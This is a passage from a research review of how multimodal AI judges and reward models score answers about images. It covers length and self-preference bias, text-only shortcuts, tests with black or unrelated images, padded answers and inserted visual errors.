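LLaVA-Critic-7B, which did so badly at recognising hallucination in Xiong and colleagues' tests, agreed most often with the reference verdicts and had the highest length bias of the ten judges. In one case it chose the longer caption even though the prompt listed conciseness as a criterion. If GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B are also biased towards long answers, a small judge with the same bias will score well for agreeing with them. The three judges at the top of the table fit that pattern. InternLM-XComposer-7B doesn't, because it agreed with the references almost as often but had a much lower length bias.

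The human check in this study does not establish whether the reference models favour longer answers. Two of the authors rated 100 answers on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed from the reference models' by an average of 0.81 points for LLaVA-Critic-70B and 0.93 for GPT-4o. The match is loose, and it covers ratings of single answers, whereas the length test used pairs. Laskar and colleagues also give no formula for their length bias, so readers can use its values to rank the judges in that study but cannot compare them with the percentage points in Zou and colleagues' work.

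Researchers can avoid doubtful preference labels by using questions with a known answer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests judges this way, pairing short correct answers with long incorrect reasoning, and short incorrect answers with long correct reasoning. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests models that choose among written options about an image. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 50.7 percent when the correct option was shorter than the others and 43.2 points higher when it was longer. The gap was 15.5 points for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

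Nobody told these models to reward depth or detail, so judging instructions cannot be the only source of the preference for longer text. But GPT-4o's gap is far smaller here than the 59 points it had as a judge on pairs sorted by informativeness. The comparison is rough because the images, questions and sorting method all differ. Still, the smaller gap would make sense if detail influences the choice less when a question is clear and has one right answer.

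### A liking for particular models

A judge may also favour text from certain models, which is easy to mistake for a preference for detail if those models write at length. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, developed Philautia-Eval to separate this preference from the quality of the text. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

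Let Φᵢⱼ be the average score that judge j gave to the captions of writer i. The method standardises these averages twice:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\text{sd}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\text{sd}_j(z_{ij})}$$

The first step compares each writer with the other writers that the same judge scored, which removes differences in how generous the judges are. The second compares that result with the other judges' results for the same writer, which removes the writer's general quality. A positive result means the judge rated the writer more highly, relative to other writers, than the other judges did.

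All twelve models had positive self-preference scores, with and without the references. Without them, the scores were 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL's rating of its own captions was a strong outlier among the judges' ratings. However, the second step also removes the size of the disagreement, so a modest difference in the original scores can produce a value near 3 if the other eleven judges agree closely.

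Some of this self-preference may again come from misreading the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook pieces of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored it below their usual average, but Gemini gave it full marks. Koyama and colleagues regard this as Gemini favouring its own text. Another possible explanation is that Gemini misread the image in the same way when it judged the caption as when it wrote it.

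Related models sometimes favoured one another too. Among four models built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, the judge favoured the other model in nine of the twelve judge-and-answerer pairings. This could affect Zou and colleagues' figures, because LLaVA-1.6-34B judged a benchmark for which it had written some of the answers, and GPT-4o judged answers by its predecessor GPT-4V. If the favoured model also wrote the more informative answer, the judge's preference for that model's style would count as informativeness bias. Sorting the results by the model that wrote each answer would test this.

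Philautia-Eval cannot show whether judges in general favour detail, because the captions were all one sentence long and the scoring instructions penalised excess information. The method also uses the twelve judges' average opinion as its standard of quality, so if they all liked the same kind of embellishment, it would count as good writing. Koyama and colleagues tested a weighted combination of five judges as a remedy for self-preference. It reduced self-preference and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did alone, but combining scores would not cancel out a preference that all five judges shared.

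## Tests that remove or replace the image

Zou and colleagues removed the image only when they tested their judges. Other studies also removed it during training, or replaced it with a black or unrelated picture. The wording of the answers stays the same in all of these tests, so a scorer that checks answers against the image should change its scores a lot.

### Reward models trained without images

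Li and colleagues trained two reward models from InternVL2-8B on each of three datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They trained one with images and the other on the same pairs without images, which replaces the score r(v, q, a) in the loss with one that depends only on the question and the answer. They tested both models, with and without images, on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

Text-only training shows how well the wording alone predicts a dataset's labels, while text-only testing of a model trained with images shows how much it learned to depend on them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

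| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A reward model given no images was on average only 1.2 points less accurate than one always given them. On POVID, the model without images picked the right answer in 99.5 percent of pairs, although the answers in each pair differ only in that one contains false statements about a picture.

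The ordinary models learned to use the image a little. On VLFeedback, accuracy fell by 4.6 points when Li and colleagues removed the images at test time. But the model trained on text alone scored only 1.7 points below the ordinary model with images, so a model could have recovered most of the 4.6 points from wording alone.

GPT-4V supplied the VLFeedback labels, so the 85.4 percent means that wording alone predicts about six in seven of GPT-4V's choices. GPT-4V may favour certain kinds of wording. Wording could also predict its choices if the stronger of the models that wrote the answers both interpret images more accurately and write in a recognisable style, because the style would then signal which answer is more accurate.

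High accuracy without images is not a fault in itself, because a good reward model should give a lower score to an answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question, whatever the picture shows. Such faults would make an answer worse in any dataset, but a pattern that comes from how one dataset was built would not carry over to the others.

### Moving to an unfamiliar dataset

Li and colleagues therefore tested each ordinary reward model on the two datasets it had not trained on.

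| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4 percent on familiar datasets to 68.1 percent on unfamiliar ones. The model trained on POVID had a perfect score on that dataset but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The text-only models also transferred poorly, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to their training dataset.

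The amount of training data explains little of this. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 questions to 3,000, making it smaller than either of the other datasets, average accuracy on unfamiliar data fell only from 79.3 to 78.8 percent. Larger models generally did better, but even the largest of the three sizes tested, with 8 billion parameters, did badly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

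A drop on new data can have many causes, such as different kinds of question or different standards among the labellers. To isolate the part connected with wording, Li and colleagues define **shortcut-failure degradation**. They take a text-only model trained on the same dataset as the ordinary one and use it to sort the pairs of an unfamiliar test set into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. The measure is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

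$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only model right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only model wrong}}$$

In a hypothetical test of 400 pairs, the text-only model gets 240 right. The ordinary model, which sees the images, gets 204 of those 240 right (85 percent) but only 72 of the other 160 (45 percent). The 40-point difference is its shortcut-failure degradation, which its overall accuracy of 69 percent does not show.

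The real values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data and averaged 39.5. Models trained and tested with images still tended to fail where a model without images failed.

The calculation resembles the one for informativeness bias, except that a trained model does the sorting. It can therefore detect any pattern in the wording, including ones nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show what the pattern is. It also somewhat overstates the reliance on shortcuts. The two models start from the same weights and learn from the same pairs, so they will get some of the same test pairs wrong for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. If a test pair is mislabeled, for example, both models will be counted as wrong when they choose the better answer. Such overlap might account for much of a value of 14 points, but a value of 57 is hard to explain that way.

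### Length is one shortcut among several

The preferred answer was usually longer in RLHF-V and VLFeedback and usually shorter in POVID, so the text-only models could have used length to identify it. Li and colleagues tested this by discarding pairs from each test set until preferred and rejected answers were equally long overall. The models' accuracy on their own datasets fell slightly but stayed high, so most of what they had learned from the wording was something other than length.

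The transfer results are consistent with this. A model that had learned from RLHF-V only to prefer the longer answer would be right on about 31.5 percent of POVID pairs, but the model trained on RLHF-V scored 75 percent.

Another pattern is that rejected answers in POVID contain irrelevant description, which a model can learn to penalise without checking whether it is true. Li and colleagues constructed a test case by slightly rewording two answers, and both the ordinary model and the text-only one then scored the wrong answer higher. This is only one constructed case, but it shows a reward model penalising extra description, which most prompted judges prefer. Whether a reward model favours or penalises extra description depends on its training pairs.

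Li and colleagues suggest that models learn these patterns because text is easier to learn from than an image, where the relevant detail may be small. Their training may have added to the imbalance, because they froze the vision encoder (the part that converts the image into numbers) and adjusted only the layers after it. Letting the model divide each image into more tiles for finer detail generally improved accuracy on unfamiliar data and reduced shortcut-failure degradation, though going from 6 tiles to 12 barely reduced that degradation further.

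### Judges given a black or unrelated picture

A prompted judge can also score answers without using the image, even though it has no such training pairs from which to learn a dataset's patterns. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this on 26 vision-language models. Each model scored an answer from 1 to 10 with the correct question and image, then scored the same answer again with one or both of those inputs changed or removed.

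Lee and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write new questions about pictures from 29 existing benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected any that a reader could answer without seeing the picture. GPT-5 mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the answers. There are about 200 test items for each change.

The measure is called bias-deviation. With y for the original score and ŷ for the score after the change, it is the average over all items of

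$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}, \qquad y>1$$

The denominator is the largest possible drop, since 1 is the lowest score. If a score falls from 9 to 7, the value is 2/8, or 0.25. If it falls from 9 to 1, the value is 1. Despite the name, a high value is good, because it means the judge lowered its score when the input was missing or mismatched.

The measure counts drops in score but not rises, so a judge whose scores vary from one run to the next will score above zero. A judge that gave 8 or 9 at random would go from 9 to 8 a quarter of the time and reach 0.03 without reacting to the change of image. The lowest result for the black image, 0.049 for GPT-4.1 mini, is barely distinguishable from no reaction.

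The table shows the average for all judges and the results for three models from late 2025, each using extended reasoning. Their makers have since released newer models.

| Change | Average | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
| Black image | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
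| Question removed | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
| Question removed and image black | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |

Based on the average values, an answer that started with a score of 9 would fall to 1.2 with an unrelated question, 4.9 with an unrelated image and 6.7 with a black image. Judges almost always noticed when the answer didn't match the question, which they could tell from the text alone, but were much less reliable at noticing when it didn't match the image.

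The benchmark studies left open whether judges miss errors because their vision is too weak to see them, and this comparison helps answer that question. Lee and colleagues chose the replacement images at random, so the mismatch is usually obvious. In one published case, the task was to calculate sums from a financial report, and the replacement image showed elephants in water. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, wrote that the image showed elephants and contained no financial data. It then concluded that this did not affect the task and praised the answer for reading the figures correctly. Weak vision can't explain that verdict, though it may still explain missed errors in small details, which this test does not cover.

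### Why the models differ so much

Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave nearly the lowest possible score to answers about the wrong image, while GPT-5.1 took off less than a third of the available points. The other OpenAI judges took off similar shares, between 0.16 and 0.34, when the image was unrelated. Some leading models of late 2025 therefore do use the image when judging, while others largely ignore it.

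General ability does not account for the difference. Lee and colleagues point to o3, a strong reasoning model that scored only 0.337 with an unrelated image, and suggest that how developers train a model matters more. Size did not reliably help either. LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained for judging, scored 0.250 on the same test, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.452.

Extended reasoning usually helped. With a black image, it raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.539 to 0.680 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 0.113 to 0.391. But o3, o4-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini still reacted weakly at high reasoning effort.

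The instructions may be part of the explanation. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-5, when told to consider only hallucination, was the best of their judges at telling which of two answers had less of it. Lee and colleagues tell the judge that an image is given, but ask it to assess only how well the response follows the instruction, not whether it agrees with the image. A model that can find visual errors when asked for them may not look for them when asked for an overall score. This is only a possibility, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different models and the two tasks are very different, but prompting GPT-5 mini to inspect the image did raise its scores on the black and unrelated images.

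### Allowing judges to decline

A judge with no picture might reasonably decline to give a score, but the original prompt did not allow that. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and let them write "N/A" when they could not evaluate the response. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge wrote "N/A".

| Change | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
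|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 0.0 | 22.6 | 18.6 |
| Unrelated image | 4.0 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| Black image | 8.8 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| Question removed | 52.0 | 51.0 | 3.9 |
| Question removed and image black | 87.3 | 95.6 | 20.1 |

Lee and colleagues left out the refusals and recalculated the results for the remaining items. The overall scores changed little, so they conclude that forcing the models to give a number had not created the effect. That conclusion is sound for the black image. GPT-5 mini declined to score only 8.8 percent of those items, and its deviation on the rest was 0.12, compared with 0.11 before. It could have said that it was unable to judge the answer, but in most cases it gave a score close to the original one.

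This does not hold for the condition without a question or an image. The overall score averages nine tests, so large changes in some are diluted by the four in which a good judge's score should stay the same and these judges almost never declined. With neither input, GPT-5 mini declined to score 87.3 percent of the items. If a refusal counts as a full drop, its deviation rises from 0.34 to about 0.89, while for the black image it rises only to about 0.20. The average of 0.547 in this condition therefore partly reflects a prompt that required a number. LLaVA-Critic-7B was an exception and still gave scores to four out of five of these answers.

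### What could have earned the scores

Some answers deserve a fair score even without the picture. In one black-image item, the question is whether the front of a logistics building is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The answer given is metal, on the grounds that large warehouses usually have metal cladding. A judge could accept that from general knowledge, but the answer also includes a claim that the photograph shows a flat, uniform surface.

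In one item, the judge receives an answer without the question or the image. The answer is that if BC were a diameter, angle BAC would be a right angle, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is always a right angle. Lee and colleagues count a high score on this item as a failure, even though the geometry is correct and the answer repeats enough of the question for a judge to reconstruct it.

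Other high scores can't be justified this way. One question asks for a running total along a spiral of numbers, returning to zero after each 5. The answer gives 6, based on the claim that only 1, 2 and 3 come after the last 5. GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10 with both the real image and a black one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the judge checking the reasoning without checking whether the numbers were in the image. GPT-5.1 made a worse error in its feedback on the black image, where it wrote that the spiral showed the last 5 followed by 1, 2 and 3. It reported the answer's claim as its own observation, much as the judges in Zou and colleagues' open book and cat examples did with false details.

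If a judge's score stays the same when the image is removed, the score cannot have depended on checking the image. But the judge may not have been rewarding length or fluency either. In the spiral example, the judge praises clear reasoning and correct arithmetic. A judge might also assume that the answer describes the image correctly, or start from a high score and subtract only for faults it can find in the text. Each of these habits would produce the same low deviation as a preference for polished writing, and the test can't distinguish between them because the answer never changes. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes the answer and keeps the image, such as the separate test in which Lee and colleagues padded answers with redundant sentences.

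### When the verdict does change

A large reaction is also hard to interpret, because a judge may be responding to the presence of an image rather than its content. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on a task where the image should make no difference. The judges labeled a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" as figurative or literal in a given sentence. They saw the sentence alone, with a picture of the correct reading, or with a picture of the opposite reading, and the prompt told them to ignore any picture.

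Adding the correct picture changed 20.5 percent of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4 percent. The figures were 10.0 and 9.1 percent for GPT-5.2, and 10.9 and 11.8 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37 percent of the differences were in the direction the pictures supported. Agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7 and 54.7 percent in all three conditions because the changes cancelled out.

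The judges in this study labelled sentences, so the rates do not carry over to scoring answers about images. Still, the result weakens the inference from Gemini-3-Pro's 0.912 on the black-image test that the model checks each claim in an answer against a real picture when it has one. The 0.912 shows only that the model detected the missing picture.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (October 2026) makes the same objection to blank images. Its four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77 percent of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57 percent when it was mismatched. Its four general open-weight judges changed theirs less often for the blank image (24 percent) than for the mismatched one (41 percent). In Lee and colleagues' study, every proprietary judge lowered its scores more for an unrelated image than for a black one. The two studies may disagree about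 proprietary judges because one counts changed verdicts and the other measures how far scores drop, but the disagreement still means that testing with a blank image is a poor substitute for testing with a wrong one.

A stricter test is to edit the image so that the correct verdict changes while the text stays the same. Judges in the October study changed their verdict in 41 percent of such cases on average. The rate was only 3.8 percent when the experimenters re-encoded the image without altering what it showed, so the judges were not just reacting to any change in the pixels. In some of the remaining 59 percent of cases, the judge may have been unable to see the edited detail rather than ignoring the picture. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* therefore recommends always reporting such results with a check of whether the judge can detect the relevant detail in the original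 image.

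## Tests that lengthen the answer or insert false visual details

Experiments that keep the image the same and change the answer can help show what a judge rewards, because the researchers know exactly what differs between the two answers.

### Padding with no new content

Lee and colleagues, who also ran the tests with black and unrelated images, tested the effect of length alone on 200 answers. They lengthened each answer by hand, adding redundant or filler sentences that didn't change its meaning. A judge chose the better of the two versions twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel out any bias toward the answer shown first. The judge's score was the share of comparisons in which it chose the original.

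The five judges tested did worse on this test than on one that checked whether reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict, and some strongly favoured the padded version.

The gap between the two tests is hard to interpret. The answers in the order test differ in content, so a judge can have a good reason to keep preferring one of them, whereas the padded and plain answers have the same content. A judge that didn't favour length at all could keep its choice in 80 percent of the order tests and pick the plain answer in half of the padding tests, which would give it scores of 80 and 50. Some judges' strong preference for padded answers is better evidence that they favour length.

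The filler adds no information, so the preference for padded answers can't be explained by a preference for informative ones. Chen and colleagues' earlier test could not rule out that explanation. But a judge can recognise filler without the image, so the padding test does not show whether a judge would accept a false detail in a longer answer.

Extra text in the question can shift a score too. In another test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe the image, appended the description to the question and asked the judge to score the same answer again. They measured stability as the average of

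$$1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}$$

where y is the original score and ŷ the new one, so 1 means no change. The average across all judges was 0.856. For an answer that first scored 8, that is a shift of about one point. Gemini-3-Pro was the steadiest at 0.936, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the least steady at 0.735.

In one case the image showed a travel bag that attaches to luggage, and the answer too narrowly identified it as a laptop or tablet bag. Once the question included the description, the judge accepted the answer, relying on the description's mention of a flat, rectangular shape instead of the image. However, scores moved slightly more when Lee and colleagues flipped, recoloured or otherwise altered the image (0.835), so much of the average shift may be ordinary instability.

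### One false detail in a sound answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed an answer's claims about the image while keeping its prose intact. They had a model write two worse versions of a correct answer. One changed a visual attribute, such as colour, count or position, but kept the reasoning. The other also had bad reasoning.

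Suppose a picture shows three chairs and the question is whether four guests can sit down. The correct answer says there are three chairs, so one guest will have to stand. The version with only a visual error says there are five chairs, so everyone can sit. The version with both a visual error and a reasoning error says there are five chairs, so two guests will have to stand. A reader needs the picture to reject the second answer, but not the third.

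Judges distinguished the correct answer from the doubly faulty one in more than 80 percent of pairs. When the only error was visual, their accuracy was over 10 percentage points lower.

Park and colleagues conclude that judges rely on faulty reasoning as a cue for rejecting an answer. Some of the drop would occur even if judges noticed both kinds of error equally well, because the doubly faulty answer gives them two chances to notice something. Imagine a judge that catches each kind of error 40 percent of the time, independently, and guesses when it catches neither. Its accuracy would be

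$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

with only a visual error, and

$$0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

with both. That is a 12-point drop with no special weakness for visual errors. An answer with an accurate description and bad reasoning would help to separate the two explanations, but the dataset has no such version.

### Misreading the image or following the answer

A judge that prefers the false version may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and still followed the answer's text. Zou and colleagues' examples don't show how often each happens. To measure this, Park and colleagues gave judges pairs from Chen and colleagues' benchmark in which one answer was correct and the other had only a visual error. They also asked the judges the visual question directly. When a judge ranked a pair wrongly, they counted the error as misperception if it also got the direct question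 wrong, and as following the answer's text, which they call response anchoring, if it got the direct question right.

They report results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model of the same size trained for judging. The figures are percentages of all pairs.

| Judge | Ranked correctly | Wrong, and misread the image | Wrong, but read the image correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
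| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |

In 54 percent of Qwen's errors and 60 percent of Flex-Judge's, the judge had answered the direct question correctly, so better vision alone might not have prevented those errors.

This result is also evidence about whether a judge detects a false detail but gives it too little weight, or never checks it. In Zou and colleagues' pairs, the false answer usually had another advantage, such as more information. Here the two answers are meant to differ only in the false detail, so a judge that detected it should not prefer the false answer. It might still give both the same score, which Park and colleagues' definition also counts as an error. Apart from such ties, a failure to check the claim better explains the results in the last column of the table.

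But the direct question is an imperfect test of what the judge saw, because a model that can't make out a detail will sometimes guess it correctly. Its error is then counted as anchoring instead of misperception. If Qwen guessed right in a third of the cases it misread, the 14.0 percent measured for misperception would be two-thirds of the true figure. Misperception would then account for 21.0 percent of pairs and anchoring for 9.4 percent, making misperception the more common of the two.

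How much each problem matters also depends on how often the judge reads images correctly. Suppose Qwen answered 80 percent of all the direct questions correctly. Out of every 100 pairs, it would then have misranked 16.4 of the 80 whose images it read correctly (about 21 percent) and 14.0 of the 20 whose images it misread (70 percent). Misreading the image would make an error far more likely, and anchoring would cause more errors only because the judge read most images correctly.

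These two judges preferred the correct answer in at least 69 percent of pairs, so Park and colleagues overstate the problem when they say in their conference slides that judges reject bad reasoning but miss fluent visual errors. Both judges are small models, and the gap between reasoning and visual errors may be different in larger ones.

### FOCUS and the format of the judgment

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on four large models from early 2026: Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Stronger models have come out since. The paper's benchmark, FOCUS, covers both answers about images and generated images, but only the answers are relevant here.

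The test uses 600 image questions from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the original answers, which people reviewed. The same model then inserted one of 18 kinds of error into each answer, with instructions to keep the result plausible. Human annotators compared each edited answer with its original and kept 1,253 edits that were subtle but serious enough to deserve a lower score.

Khan and colleagues defined failure differently for each of the three judging formats. A judge scoring a single answer from 1 to 5 failed if the edited answer got the same score as the original. In a pairwise comparison, it failed if it did not choose the original alone. When it had the original as a reference, it failed if it gave the edited answer full marks. The table shows failure rates in percent. "By criterion" means that the judge gave separate verdicts on qualities such as visual grounding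 and completeness.

| Format | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Single answer, by criterion | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Pairwise, by criterion | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Single answer with reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

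The plain prompt for single answers included instructions to consider agreement with the image and the absence of hallucinations. Even so, between a third and almost half of the errors left the score unchanged. Adding a scoring guide raised this share slightly for all four judges, most of all for Claude Opus 4.6, where it reached 47.6 percent. The guide reserved the top score for an "insightful, detailed, and thorough answer", which may have drawn the judges' attention away from errors.

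Based on these results, Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison by criterion. But their results for 473 edits that annotators considered harmless, such as paraphrases, weaken that recommendation. The next table shows the percentage of edits that did not affect the judgment, averaged across the four judges. This percentage should be low for real errors and high for harmless edits.

| Format | Real error | Harmless edit |
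|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain prompt | 39.7 | 46.1 |
| Single answer, by criterion | 28.5 | 33.3 |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Pairwise, by criterion | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| Single answer with reference | 18.9 | 22.5 |

The two columns are close in every format. In single-answer scoring with the plain prompt, a real error changed the score 60 percent of the time and a harmless edit 54 percent of the time. Any change counts as detecting the error, even a higher score, so a judge with unstable scores can appear to detect errors. Asking for separate criteria reduced the share of missed errors by 11 points, but it also made judges react to 13 percent more of the harmless edits. This is partly because, under the scoring rule, a judge that gives several scores fails only if all the relevant ones stay the same, so it has more chances to register a change.

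The pairwise results are even harder to interpret. If Khan and colleagues counted harmless edits the same way as errors, the judges chose the original over the edited version in about 85 percent of pairs, whether or not the edit had introduced an error. The low failure rate would then show that the judges can recognize the original, but not that they found the error in the edited version. If the second column counts only ties, the judges picked a winner in about 85 percent of pairs where neither answer was better, even though the plain prompt let them call the answers equally good. Either reading casts doubt on the apparent advantage of the pairwise format.

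The judges may have had some reason to penalize the harmless edits. These also came from attempts to insert an error, so some may have made the answer slightly worse, though not enough to deserve a lower score. Where the annotators drew the line between harmless and harmful edits affects both columns.

Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest failure rate in every pairwise test. It also generated the original answers, so they match its interpretation of the images. This may have given it an advantage over the other judges in identifying the original.

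More reasoning did not consistently help judges. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a higher reasoning setting reduced failures in single-answer scoring but generally increased them in pairwise comparison. In Lee and colleagues' tests, extended reasoning usually made judges more sensitive to a missing image.

### Adding details and removing them

FOCUS includes errors that add detail to an answer and errors that remove it. A judge that favours detail should do badly on the additions and well on the removals.

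In one FOCUS example, the original answer about a rainy street scene describes a green lamppost, pedestrians with umbrellas and a taxi. The edited version adds a glowing "Walk" signal to the lamppost and gives one pedestrian a bright red shopping bag, neither of which is in the picture. FOCUS has 83 edits of this kind, and another 55 in which the edited answer draws conclusions that the image does not support.

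One of the 64 omissions involves a question about how many animals are in a pasture and what the Border Collie is doing. The edited answer leaves out that there are 12 sheep and 3 alpacas and that the dog is sitting and watching them. Another 67 edits replace specific words with general ones, such as "feline" for "orange tabby cat" and "stack of items" for a stack of hardcover books. Another 43 remove mood, intention or other context.

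In total, 138 edits add claims and 174 remove detail. A judge that always chose the more detailed answer would fail on the first group and succeed on the second, so an overall failure rate would largely obscure this preference. Subtracting the judge's accuracy on additions from its accuracy on removals would reveal it, much as informativeness bias does for natural pairs. The published chart instead puts invented details, omissions and over-general wording in the same category as wrong objects, colours and positions.

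That category, called visual grounding, was one of the two hardest in single-answer scoring. The other covered cultural cues, context and internal contradictions. Pairwise comparison greatly reduced failures in both. Khan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to small mismatches in otherwise fluent text, but a judge doesn't always need the image to detect omissions in the visual grounding category. In the pasture example, a judge could tell from the question alone that the answer left out the counts.

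The 187 edits to long-form answers have the same problem. One edit to a story about a woman fleeing through a station replaces her whitening knuckles with creaking black leather gloves, although her hands are bare in the picture. A judge has to look at the image to catch that error. Another edit makes a poem about a ruined amusement ride cheerful when the user asked for a wistful one, which a judge can catch from the request alone. A judge could therefore have a low failure rate on long answers by checking them against the instructions, even if it overlooked details like the gloves.

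### Errors that judges name but do not penalise

An unchanged score doesn't prove that a judge missed the error. The judge may have detected it but rated it too minor to deduct a point on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues checked for this by using Gemini-2.5-Flash to search the Gemini judge's explanations of its verdicts for any mention of a mistake.

Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only slightly. The gain was larger in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison, and the judge also described a mistake without lowering the score more often in single-answer scoring. Khan and colleagues conclude that judges "often" recognise errors without penalising them, but the small gain suggests that this explains only a minority of the failures. The check may even overstate this share, since Gemini-2.5-Flash looked for any mistake, not specifically the one inserted.

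But a short explanation may leave out things the judge noticed. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the judge directly about the image, whether or not its explanation mentioned the relevant detail. Asking the four large judges such questions would show how many of their failures come from misreading the image.

### Confident wording

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a confident tone. The 55 FOCUS edits that add unsupported conclusions come closest, because their instructions call for definitive, assertive claims. In one example, a child has let go of a red balloon. The edited answer adds that a gust of wind startled the child, who will start to cry and stop a birthday party.

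If a judge accepts this version, its length, detail and storytelling are as plausible an explanation as its tone. The edit adds a cause, an emotion and a consequence, and the original answer already said confidently that the balloon would inevitably pop.

To test tone, a researcher would have to change only how certain a claim sounds, for example from "the train leaves from Track 4" to "the train appears to leave from Track 4". The researcher would need to compare the two answers once with a sign that clearly shows Track 4 and once with a sign that shows Track 7. A judge that checked the sign should prefer the confident answer in the first case and might prefer the cautious one in the second, since it is less misleading. A judge swayed by tone would prefer the confident answer both times.

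### Edited errors and natural ones

When researchers insert errors into an answer, they know which version is right, but these errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make on their own. In a pairwise test, the edited answer usually matches the original except in a few places, so the judge can compare the texts and check only the details that differ. Answers written independently by two models usually differ throughout, and both may contain mistakes.

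A reference answer gives judges a similar shortcut, since they can match its wording. When Khan and colleagues replaced the original reference with a newly generated paraphrase, Gemini-3.1-Pro's failure rate rose from 15.1 to 18.8 percent and Qwen3.5-397B's from 21.8 to 23.1 percent. The increases are small, but they suggest that matching the wording had helped the judges somewhat.

Editing can also leave traces in the wording. Li and colleagues' text-only reward model used such traces to identify the altered answers in POVID, but it had trained on thousands of pairs of original and altered answers. A prompted judge would not necessarily detect the same patterns.

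Natural errors can also be harder to catch because the judge may share the misreading that produced them, as Gemini 2.5 Pro perhaps did with its beehive caption. Inserted errors don't come from a misreading, because an editor deliberately makes a correct answer false.

Edited errors are also harder to detect for other reasons. Khan and colleagues asked for errors that a casual reader would miss and discarded obvious ones. One edit changed the strawberries on a table to raspberries throughout the answer, so the text didn't contradict itself. Another changed a percentage on a billboard and included new calculations that all matched it. A weaker model's natural errors may come with clumsy wording or bad logic, which would give the judge other reasons to reject the answer. Park and colleagues also note that models are better at writing subtle visual errors on request than at detecting them.

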